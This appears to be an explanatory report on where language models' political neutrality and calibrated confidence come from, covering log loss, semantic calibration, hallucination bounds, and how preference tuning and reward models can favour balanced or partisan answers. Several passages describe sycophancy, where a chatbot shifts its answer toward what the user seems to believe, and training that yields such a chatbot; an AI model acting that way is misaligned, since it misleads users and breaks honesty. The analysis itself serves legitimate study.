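# Neutral and evidence-following answers in language models: why training may produce them, and how deep they go

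## What neutral, calibrated and evidence-following mean, and how models are trained

Political neutrality in a language model means treating opposing political or moral positions alike in depth, tone and willingness to help. Most current chatbots approximate this on contested questions by setting out several views, citing evidence and declining to choose. Researchers and the companies that build these systems disagree about where this behaviour comes from, how deep it goes, and whether it is desirable in a machine that people consult for facts.

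In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small chat model from Meta, "Is the current war in Gaza a genocide?" and regenerated the reply until he had three different ones. One concluded that the war was not a fundamental example of genocide, and another that the evidence suggested it might be one. The third called the question complex and multifaceted, listed arguments for and against the label, and ended by recommending careful consideration and nuanced analysis. A model this small gives inconsistent answers for many reasons, so the differing verdicts are weak evidence about today's large chatbots, but users of those chatbots will recognise the form of the third reply.

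Balanced answers from models are a little puzzling, because models learn language from a vast body of writing, much of it by people arguing for a side. The same balanced answer might appear because the evidence is divided, because the developer wrote a rule requiring balance, because raters liked balance, or because the model has picked up a stock formula for any question that contains certain words.

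### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with a large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. It is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by matching the true frequencies. The result is a base model, which only continues text. After a question, it may produce an answer, more questions, or an angry comment thread, since all of these follow questions in its training text.

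Post-training covers every later stage that changes the weights to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised tuning. People, or other models, write sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, and the model trains on these samples with the same next-token procedure. If the writers answer political questions with a list of arguments on each side, the model learns to do the same.

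In preference tuning, the chatbot produces two answers to a prompt, and a human or AI rater picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers according to how likely raters are to prefer them. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the comparisons directly to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In both methods, any check on whether an answer is true comes from the raters.

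Developers also write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a method called character training in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that more closely match a list of written traits. One trait is presenting different perspectives on subjects such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration without taking sides. Another is answering in a way that nobody could identify as either conservative or liberal.

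Longer documents serve a similar purpose. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have, directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the models behind ChatGPT. An earlier summary, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says one aim is to help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to follow the document, but that they do not yet fully match it. It also says that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, whereas tone may shift with implicit cues from the user.

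A system prompt is a block of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's first message. It does not change the model's weights, so it is not a form of training. Anthropic puts its rules on political even-handedness in the system prompt of its Claude app, and has found that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Some of the neutrality that users see in the app may therefore come from the prompt rather than the model. A business that builds on the same model can leave the even-handedness rules out.

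### Three properties that look alike

Calibration concerns confidence. A model is calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure this for answers in ordinary sentences. They sample many replies to the same question, use another model to group the replies by meaning (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall together), and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Write *c* for that confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the largest group has the right answer and 0 if it does not. Perfect calibration then requires

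E[*y* − *c* | *c*] = 0,

which means that at every level of confidence the average gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

A model can be calibrated without responding to evidence about the questions it answers. If half of a hundred yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, a model that gives yes a 50% probability every time is perfectly calibrated on that set, even though no evidence about any particular question has changed its answer. A chatbot could therefore hedge on everything and still do well on calibration, provided the correct answers were split evenly between yes and no.

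Anthropic defines neutrality as giving opposing viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Stray proposes a standard that a survey could measure, called maximum equal approval. People on each side of a dispute judge whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, and the neutral answer is the one with the highest approval rate that both sides reach. If one answer wins 80% approval on the left and 20% on the right, another wins 45% on both, and a vague one wins 10% on both, the answer with 45% is neutral. For the Gaza question, he suspects that the best available answer might reach only 20% on each side, because people with strong views tend to perceive even careful coverage as hostile.

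Stray bases his case on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, and does not claim that the views have equal merit. He also does not want a model that influences nobody. A developer could train a chatbot to leave voting intentions unchanged, but this training would treat every change of mind as an error, even one made for good reasons, and the chatbot might hide crucial information or lie to prevent such changes.

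An evidence-following answer should change when the evidence changes, but not when only the framing or the asker does. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) allows a model to mirror a user's tone, but says its reasoning, coverage and factual grounding should not vary with the slant of the prompt. Anthropic's constitution has a similar requirement about evidence, which it calls calibration: Claude's uncertainty should rest on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. Sycophancy, or shifting an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, is a clear failure of evidence-following.

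### One pair of answerers, three questions

Two imaginary chatbots illustrate the differences. One is strictly neutral and treats every side of a political dispute the same way. The other's only aim is to follow the evidence.

The two chatbots would respond differently if asked whether human activity caused most of the recent global warming. The evidence that it did is overwhelming, but the question still divides political parties, especially in the United States. The strictly neutral chatbot gives the doubters' case the same space and care as the scientists' case and lets the reader decide. The evidence-following one answers yes, says how confident it is, and mentions the doubters' arguments mainly to explain why they fail. It keeps the same answer if the user then says he is a sceptic or an activist.

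Developers do not want strict neutrality on every question. Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and for factual accuracy on every topic. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only in domains where several legitimate viewpoints exist. These exceptions seem sensible, but they depend on a prior judgement about which questions are settled, and partisans dispute that judgement too. Stray meets the same difficulty with the shape of the earth. He writes that constant hedging about a round earth would be tiresome, yet he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them. The contents of the answer would then depend on who is asking, which is compatible with following the evidence only if the conclusion stays the same.

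Suppose a user asks both chatbots whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Economists have studied this for decades and still disagree, and the likely effect depends on how large the rise is and what local employers already pay. Both chatbots will report a divided literature, and on a first reading nobody could tell their answers apart. But if the user asks about a doubling instead of a modest rise, or supplies several strong new studies that all point the same way, the evidence-following chatbot revises its estimate, while the strictly neutral one keeps giving half its space to each camp for as long as both camps exist. Calibration also applies here, because a forecast such as "70% likely that employment falls by less than 1%" can turn out right or wrong, and somebody can count how often such forecasts come true.

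Nobody can score a chatbot's calibration in the ordinary way on whether abortion is wrong, because there is no answer key. A neutral chatbot only sets out the main positions in terms their holders would accept. An evidence-following chatbot's response depends on what counts as evidence. Facts bear on parts of the dispute, such as how a ban affects the number of abortions, and it should report them whichever side they help. On the core moral question, it might find no evidence to follow and give no view, as the neutral chatbot does. Or it might treat moral arguments as a kind of evidence and arrive at a degree of belief. Anthropic leaves room for this in its constitution, which includes calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions but also instructs Claude not to share personal opinions on hot-button issues like abortion by default. The company considers it honest to withhold an opinion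 openly, but dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. Users will often have trouble telling the two apart.

### What "artefact" can mean

Critics sometimes dismiss a model's neutrality, or its political lean, as an artefact. In this debate, "artefact" has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

A model can appear neutral or biased because of how it is tested. A forced-choice test, such as the Political Compass questionnaire, requires a model to agree or disagree with fixed statements, so a model that would describe both sides in conversation is recorded as taking a position. OpenAI objects that such multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use. A test can also make a model look neutral. Anthropic scored single replies to single short prompts, which cannot reveal a bias that develops over a long conversation, and the company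 warns that very different measures might give quite different results.

"Artefact" can also mean a shallow product of training, which this debate calls a learned surface. The model does show the behaviour in familiar conditions, but training has not changed what would drive its answers in others. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. For example, a chatbot might have learned to list both sides whenever the words "gun control" appear, but take a side when a user describes the same policy without them.

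In its weakest sense, the word means only that training produced the behaviour. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour is deep or shallow. A model starts with random weights and no meaningful tendencies, and its grammar, arithmetic and refusals all come from training. If coming from training made a tendency unreal, a model would have no real tendencies, and there would be no distinction between deep and shallow ones. Similarly, a person's native language comes entirely from upbringing, but she still really speaks it. The depth of a tendency depends on what training built and how it behaves in other situations.

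### Six tests of a real disposition

In this report, a disposition is a stable tendency that appears across topics, formats and pressures and has an identifiable cause inside the model. Six tests provide evidence on whether neutrality is a disposition.

1. Breadth across topics and formats. A model that answers a direct question about gun control with balance should also be balanced in essays, stories and jokes, and on disputes that no written rule names. Anthropic tries for breadth with 150 topics and nine types of task.

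2. Symmetry between sides. Paired prompts make the same request from two opposing sides, and a grader compares the answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other is a failure, even if each answer would look acceptable alone.

3. Sensitivity to evidence. Researchers change the evidence in front of the model while keeping the framing constant, and then do the reverse. A stock formula can pass a symmetry test with ease and fail this one.

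4. Stability under pressure. OpenAI writes questions on each topic from five political angles, running from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the liberal extreme speaks of racist militarization and the conservative extreme of invasion. Insistent users and long conversations apply a kind of pressure that a single prompt cannot.

5. A causal role inside the model. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies balanced answers, and then strengthen or suppress it. If balance rises and falls with the pattern across many topics, the pattern helps to cause it. A correlation alone would not show this.

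6. Persistence through further training. Researchers retrain the model on unrelated or partisan material and record how much of it they need before the neutrality goes. Enough retraining will probably remove almost any behaviour, so the useful result is a cost and not a yes or no.

Symmetry and sensitivity to evidence can conflict. A model that follows the evidence will treat the two sides of the debate over the cause of global warming differently, and so will score lower on a crude symmetry test. Anyone who reports that a model passed or failed therefore has to say which disposition they tested.

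Some argue that next-token training already pushes models toward calibrated answers, because it penalises misplaced confidence. Others think the main push comes later, from human ratings, written rules and the commercial need to keep customers of every political party. Sceptics reply that the neutrality models learn is superficial and may fail in conditions unlike those of their training. Still others argue that neutrality and evidence-following are separate aims, and that a model will sometimes have to give up one to achieve the other.

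## The case that predicting text teaches calibrated answers

A base model may learn to give calibrated answers, without any instruction to be modest or fair, because training applies the penalty −log *p* to every token.

### Why log loss rewards true probabilities

Suppose that 70% of the continuations of a passage say X, 30% say something else, and the model gives X a probability of *q*. Its average penalty is

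L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At *q* = 0.7 this comes to about 0.61. Raising *q* to 0.9 lowers the penalty on the 70% of occasions when X follows, but each of the other occasions now costs 2.30 nats, and the average rises to 0.76. At *q* = 0.99 it is 1.39, twice the cost of treating the question as a coin toss. The slope of L is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7. The same algebra works for any other share, so the cheapest prediction is always the true one.

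"True" here means the share of texts that say X. If 70% of writers get a fact wrong, the model minimises its loss by giving the error a probability of 0.7.

A real network could fall well short of this ideal, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to expect it to come close on at least one crude measure. One can take every statement to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. If the model gives these statements too much probability in total, setting *s* slightly below 1 lowers the loss. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 equals the gap between the total probability the model gives these statements and the frequency with which they occur in the text. A training procedure that can make such a simple change should therefore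 not stop while the gap remains.

### From tokens to meanings

Calibration on tokens alone does little for users, who want to know how far to trust an answer, however it is worded. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens and mostly produce gibberish.

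The grouping of replies by meaning that Nakkiran and colleagues use is one example of a collapsing function, their term for any rule that assigns every possible reply to a class. The model's probability for a meaning *k* is the sum over all the replies that express it:

π(*k*) = Σ *p*(*z*), over all replies *z* with meaning *k*.

If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.2 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.1, then its semantic confidence in Paris is their sum, 0.7. The next-token training objective doesn't include this number, and the model never outputs it, so it isn't obvious why it should match the model's accuracy.

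If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, a simple rule can improve it. Whenever the confidence is 70%, the rule lowers the probability of every reply in the leading class until the class has 60%, and scales up the rest. This reduces the average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal when no rule of this kind lowers its loss, and they prove that this is equivalent to calibration.

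The core of the proof fits in a few lines. Let *c* be the confidence in the leading class and *a* the accuracy at that level of confidence. A rule multiplies the probability of every reply in the class by e^τ and then rescales. The average loss changes by

ln(1 − *c* + *c*e^τ) − *a*τ,

and the slope of this at τ = 0 is *c* − *a*. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative τ reduces the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small positive τ does. Only when the two are equal is there nothing to gain. The proof holds for any collapsing function and any model, with no assumption about how the model came about.

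The rest of the argument is less secure. To apply this equivalence to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that base models are locally loss-optimal with respect to any rule that is easy for the model to learn. Their reasoning is that pretraining should already have made the improvements that are easy to learn. Earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues proves a similar result for networks in general. If small networks can represent a set of rules, then those rules can't further reduce the loss of the best network of a slightly larger size. But pretraining does not find the best network of any size. A more practical reason to expect local optimality is that developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. They often don't do this with image classifiers, which are sometimes badly overconfident.

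The argument also depends on which rules are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make a Paris-type answer less likely, it has to shift the probabilities of its first token. To do that, it must already have some estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if this estimate is easy to compute at every point in the reply, a small circuit on top of the model can apply the rule token by token. This shows that a slightly larger model could represent the rule, but not that training would find it. They present the whole argument as a conjecture with experimental support.

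### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed among the possible meanings. The model needs to predict what it is likely to say, which is easier than working out what is right. They therefore expect base models to be calibrated on ordinary questions. They also predict that preference tuning and reinforcement learning can break the calibration, because these methods do not use log loss. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break it too, because on a hard problem the model cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

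They tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contain mathematics problems (GSM8K at grade-school level and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition level), and two contain factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They sampled 50 replies to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got far more questions wrong. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

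Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between Mistral-7B and two versions of it, one with supervised tuning and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory well, because supervised tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

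Chain of thought damaged calibration on the mathematics problems, and base models were unexpectedly underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many individual chains of reasoning went wrong, so that answer's share was well below 100%.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to output, straight after the question, the distribution of answers the model would eventually give. The underlying model tended to be well calibrated when the add-on learned this well, but not when it learned badly, which happened mostly in the chain-of-thought cases. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model size and answer style on a single dataset, so it supports the theory but doesn't prove it.

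All the tests used questions with short, checkable answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, treats it as an open question whether the same calibration holds for answers that take several dependent steps. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, also found that models can give quite different distributions of answers to two paraphrases of one question. Sampling one answer from each of six paraphrases gave a better guide to whether an answer was right than sampling six answers from a single wording. A model's confidence may thus depend partly on the phrasing of a question rather than its meaning, which weakens the hope that calibration will also make models indifferent to framing.

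### Calibrated models still make things up

A good predictor of text can be an unreliable source of facts. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of the reviews. The web contains many such claims, and no rule lets anyone work out which of the unseen ones are true. A calibrated model must leave some probability for claims that did not appear in its training text, because new text will contain them. A classic statistical estimate puts the right amount at the fraction of claims that appeared exactly once. But the model cannot tell true unseen claims from false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The result is a lower bound:

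rate of false claims ≥ fraction of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber the facts by more. If half of the lunch reports in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

The proof assumes error-free training text, so bad data cannot explain the model's errors. It also assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. It does not cover facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Kalai and colleagues extend it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". On their account, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays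 wrong.

These errors are compatible with semantic calibration. A base model that spreads its probability over a hundred dates for an obscure birthday has low confidence in each of them, and anyone who samples 50 replies will see that they disagree. But a user normally sees only one reply, with one specific date.

Kalai and colleagues stress that false claims are inevitable only for a model that matches the distribution of its training text. A system that answers from a table of known answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never make a false claim, but it would predict text very poorly. After pretraining, a developer therefore has to teach the model to admit ignorance in the right places.

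"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers mostly reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a decent answer containing an invented fact. The paper proposes stating a threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, which is nine points at *t* = 0.9. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*.

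Grading of this kind pushes models to commit themselves. Whatever makes a chatbot hedge on gun control, it is unlikely to be the benchmarks.

### How post-training damages calibration, and how to repair it

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions and that the version after reinforcement learning was clearly worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had already reported similar harm from preference tuning, also on multiple-choice questions. Those models are now obsolete, and companies have published few calibration figures since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed nine more recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found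 calibration results in none of them.

The recent evidence therefore comes from smaller open models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. They also counted confident errors, which are wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more.

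| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

These are large effects, but the measure exaggerates them somewhat. Huang and colleagues compute confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in one reply, so the score is lower when a model could phrase the same answer in several ways. Post-training probably makes phrasing more uniform, which would raise the score even if the model's confidence in the answer itself stayed the same. But phrasing doesn't explain all of the effect. When they drew ten new replies to each question that had produced a confident error, the post-trained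 models gave the same false answer in 68% of cases.

At least some of the overconfidence is also a habit tied to the chat format. Huang and colleagues gave post-trained models the same bare prompts that they had given the base models, without the markers that normally surround a user's message. Confident errors in Llama-3-8B fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for its base model. The share of the increase over the base model that remains without the chat format is about half for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for Llama-3-8B. These counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the weights cause most of the overconfidence.

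*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces much of the miscalibration in post-trained models to the way they assess their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find that a model is markedly more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer supplied by the user, whereas a calibrated model's confidence would not depend on who proposed the answer.

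Several groups have tried to restore the calibration lost in post-training or to prevent its loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took one Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and tuned it in three ways on the same data. Supervised tuning restored well-calibrated confidence, while further reinforcement learning and DPO did not, which again is what one would expect if log loss produces calibration. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the original base model to correct the confidence of the post-trained model. Huang and colleagues changed DPO to limit how far training can push the preferred answer above the rejected one when the model is uncertain. In Mistral-7B, this removed up to 35% of the confident errors that standard DPO produced. Fixes applied after training, such as warning prompts or asking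 the model to check itself, removed at most 8%.

Training can also reward calibration directly. The usual reinforcement learning for factual and mathematical tasks gives a reply 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a model that repeats one wrong answer eight times gets the same reward as a model that gives eight different wrong answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward. The model answers each question eight times. A correct reply earns the fraction of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong reply earns the fraction that disagree with it. If five replies are right and three are wrong, each wrong reply earns 5/7 when all three give the same answer and 1 when they all differ. This reward leads wrong answers to spread out and right answers to cluster, so agreement among replies becomes a usable sign of correctness.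 Averaged over four datasets, calibration error fell from 0.259 to 0.111 for a Qwen model, from 0.173 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.201 to 0.130 for a Mistral model. Accuracy mostly held steady, with small losses on some datasets.

So post-training does not have to ruin calibration, although common versions of it do. But calculating the reward that Yu and colleagues use requires knowing which replies are correct.

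### From calibration to neutrality

Every experiment described so far used questions with an answer key, which moral disputes lack. The theory still applies to such disputes, but it predicts that most replies will take a side. In the theory, the "correct" answer is whatever followed the question in the text. If 60% of the texts that answer a question about capital punishment oppose it, a calibrated base model will oppose it in about 60% of its replies and support it in most of the others. It will give a balanced survey of the arguments about as often as people write one after that question, which is not often on most of the internet. The 60% is also a share of texts, not of people, so it depends on who writes a lot and which sources the developer collected.

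Partisan prompts add to the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of text at once if it can easily tell them apart. They are discussing trivia and mathematics, but the same reasoning applies to politics. Party newsletters are easy to recognise, and a model that recognises one lowers its loss by continuing in the same voice. Next-token training thus rewards a model for changing its answer when only the framing has changed, whereas an evidence-following model should keep its answer the same.

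A chatbot's cautious tone also doesn't show that it is well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. They note that a model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. For example, a chatbot might produce the sentence "experts disagree about this" with 99% probability every time a certain topic comes up. The sentence would express doubt even though the model's distribution over possible responses contained almost none, and that distribution would be the same whether or not experts disagreed.

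Pretraining may still supply much of what a neutral answer needs. To predict arguments about abortion from every side, a model has to learn what each side says, in terms its members would use, and roughly how common each position is. Later training can teach the model to use that knowledge to write a fair summary. When a political dispute depends on facts that people can eventually check, such as how many jobs a wage rise will eliminate, the case for inherited calibration is about as good as it is for trivia. But knowing every side's arguments also helps a model write excellent propaganda, and training on log loss doesn't reward fair summaries over propaganda or the reverse.

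### Does the truth help a model predict?

Defenders have a better argument than calibration alone, which is that pretraining favours a true account of the world because it is the most efficient way to predict many different texts. Court records, travel diaries, weather logs and engineering manuals are partly independent of each other, but they largely agree because they describe the same world. Errors have no such common cause, so they vary from source to source. A model that has learned the facts can use them to predict all of these sources, but it has to memorise each error separately. Even a partisan newsletter is easier to predict for a model that has learned which facts its writer is leaving out.

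Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on a small scale. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one set of texts, while in another they followed a single false rule applied to every problem of a given type. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

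When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, so training favoured the truth even though truth and error were equally common. Smaller models showed no preference. The usual measure makes the effect look much stronger. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the text, as earlier studies did, the model preferred the correct one 87% of the time. Most of that apparent advantage arises because random errors are hard to predict, so the model divides its probability among many possible errors and gives each a small share.

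The preference for truth disappeared against the single false rule. Scores ran from 43.5% to 48.8% across the model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. In larger models, with up to three billion parameters, he varied how the wrong answer in the text was chosen from a fixed set of possibilities. When the choice followed a pattern the model could learn, the score dropped from about 55% to about 43%. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. The models partly rejected it, and he has no explanation for this. He also withdrew his original claim that the models prefer truth because it compresses better, after it turned out that two experiments designed to show this had measured something else.

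These are tiny models trained on artificial problems, and a large model trained on web text has far more ways to catch an error. It might detect, for example, that a false rule about arithmetic conflicts with the shop receipts in its training text. But the experiment does show the weak point in the argument, which is that errors scatter only when people make them independently. Political falsehoods seldom arise that way. A partisan myth spreads from a source as people copy it from each other, and it usually fits their other beliefs. For a model learning to predict text, it is therefore much more like Krestnikov's false rule than his random errors.

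Popular misconceptions raise the same difficulty outside politics. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their calibration result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human mistakes. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text among the causes of false answers, and add that post-training reduces some of these errors, including conspiracy theories. If so, the later stages of training, rather than text prediction, move the model toward the truth on questions that many people get wrong in the same way.

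The composition of the text also matters. Krestnikov gave truth and error equal space, but a corpus may contain fifty copies of a rumour and one correction, and a modest preference for the truth would have to overcome that ratio. Sources that look independent may all come from one press release, one country or one social class, and the model has no sure way to tell.

Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would leave two gaps. A model can learn that a claim is false and still produce it because the claim fits the text being continued. The argument also depends on there being a fact that all the sources are responding to. There is such a fact about how a tariff affects prices, but philosophers dispute whether there is one about whether a fetus has a right to life. If there is, the writers in the corpus have not converged on it.

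## The case that human ratings, written rules and the market reward neutral answers

Since balanced surveys are rare in the training text, something after pretraining has to make them the usual answer. Human ratings could do this even if no rater set out to reward balance. Written rules could require balance directly, and companies have commercial reasons to want it.

### How partisan raters can favour a balanced answer

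Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning the results of paired contests into scores. If answer *a* has the score *r*(*a*), the probability that a rater prefers it to answer *b* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

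Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about gun control by arguing for the left, arguing for the right, or setting out both cases. Left-wing raters value the left-wing answer at 2, the balanced answer at 1 and the right-wing answer at −2. Right-wing raters also value the balanced answer at 1, but swap the other two values. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that people like their own side's case best and much prefer a fair summary to the other side's case.

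Choosing between a balanced answer and a left-wing one, a left-wing rater picks the balanced answer 27% of the time and a right-wing rater picks it 95% of the time. If the raters are evenly split, the balanced answer wins 61% of the time, and by symmetry it does equally well against a right-wing answer. It therefore ranks first overall, although it is neither group's favourite. The left-wing answer overtakes it once more than about 66% of raters are on the left. If 80% are, the balanced answer beats the left-wing one only 41% of the time.

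A 61% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 0.45 in the reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning can turn this into a near-universal habit. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting away from the model it started as. Under the standard penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model argues for the left 45% of the time, argues for the right 45% of the time, and gives a balanced answer 10% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the tuned model gives the balanced answer about 91% of the time. The same calculation with 80% left-wing raters produces a model that argues for the left about 98% of the time. How consistently a chatbot gives balanced answers is therefore a poor guide to how strongly anyone preferred them.

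Raters also have to like the balanced answer enough. In this example, with evenly split raters, it beats either partisan answer more than half the time only if both sides value it above zero, the midpoint between the values they give their own side's answer and their opponents'. If both sides find it evasive and value it at −1, it wins 39% of the time.

Neutral answers can lose their advantage if the model can tell which side the user is on. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, and the prompt often reveals its writer's politics through loaded words or earlier messages. If the people who rate answers to left-wing prompts are mostly on the left, the left-wing answer beats the balanced one up to 73% of the time. The right-wing answer does equally well on right-wing prompts. Training then produces a sycophantic chatbot that agrees with each user.

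Pooled ratings therefore favour balance only when the raters are politically mixed and the model cannot infer the user's side. Little is public about the politics of the large companies' raters. Chatbots that store past conversations will also be able to infer their users' beliefs more easily.

### What reward models do with hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's politics or a random lapse of judgement. They prove that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and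 a reward model that can assign any scores.

Borda count favors the balanced answer slightly more than a head-to-head vote does. When 68% of raters are left-wing, the left-wing answer narrowly beats the balanced one head-to-head. But the balanced answer still has the highest Borda score, because it beats the right-wing answer 73% of the time, while the left-wing answer does so only 67% of the time. The left-wing answer overtakes it when about 70% of raters are left-wing.

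If a developer could average how much raters value each answer, the balanced answer would score highest until 75% of the raters were on the left, because the average would fully reflect how much the minority dislikes the left answer. Borda count tends to give less weight to such strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the students who need them lose far more than the others gain. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the averages from comparisons alone.

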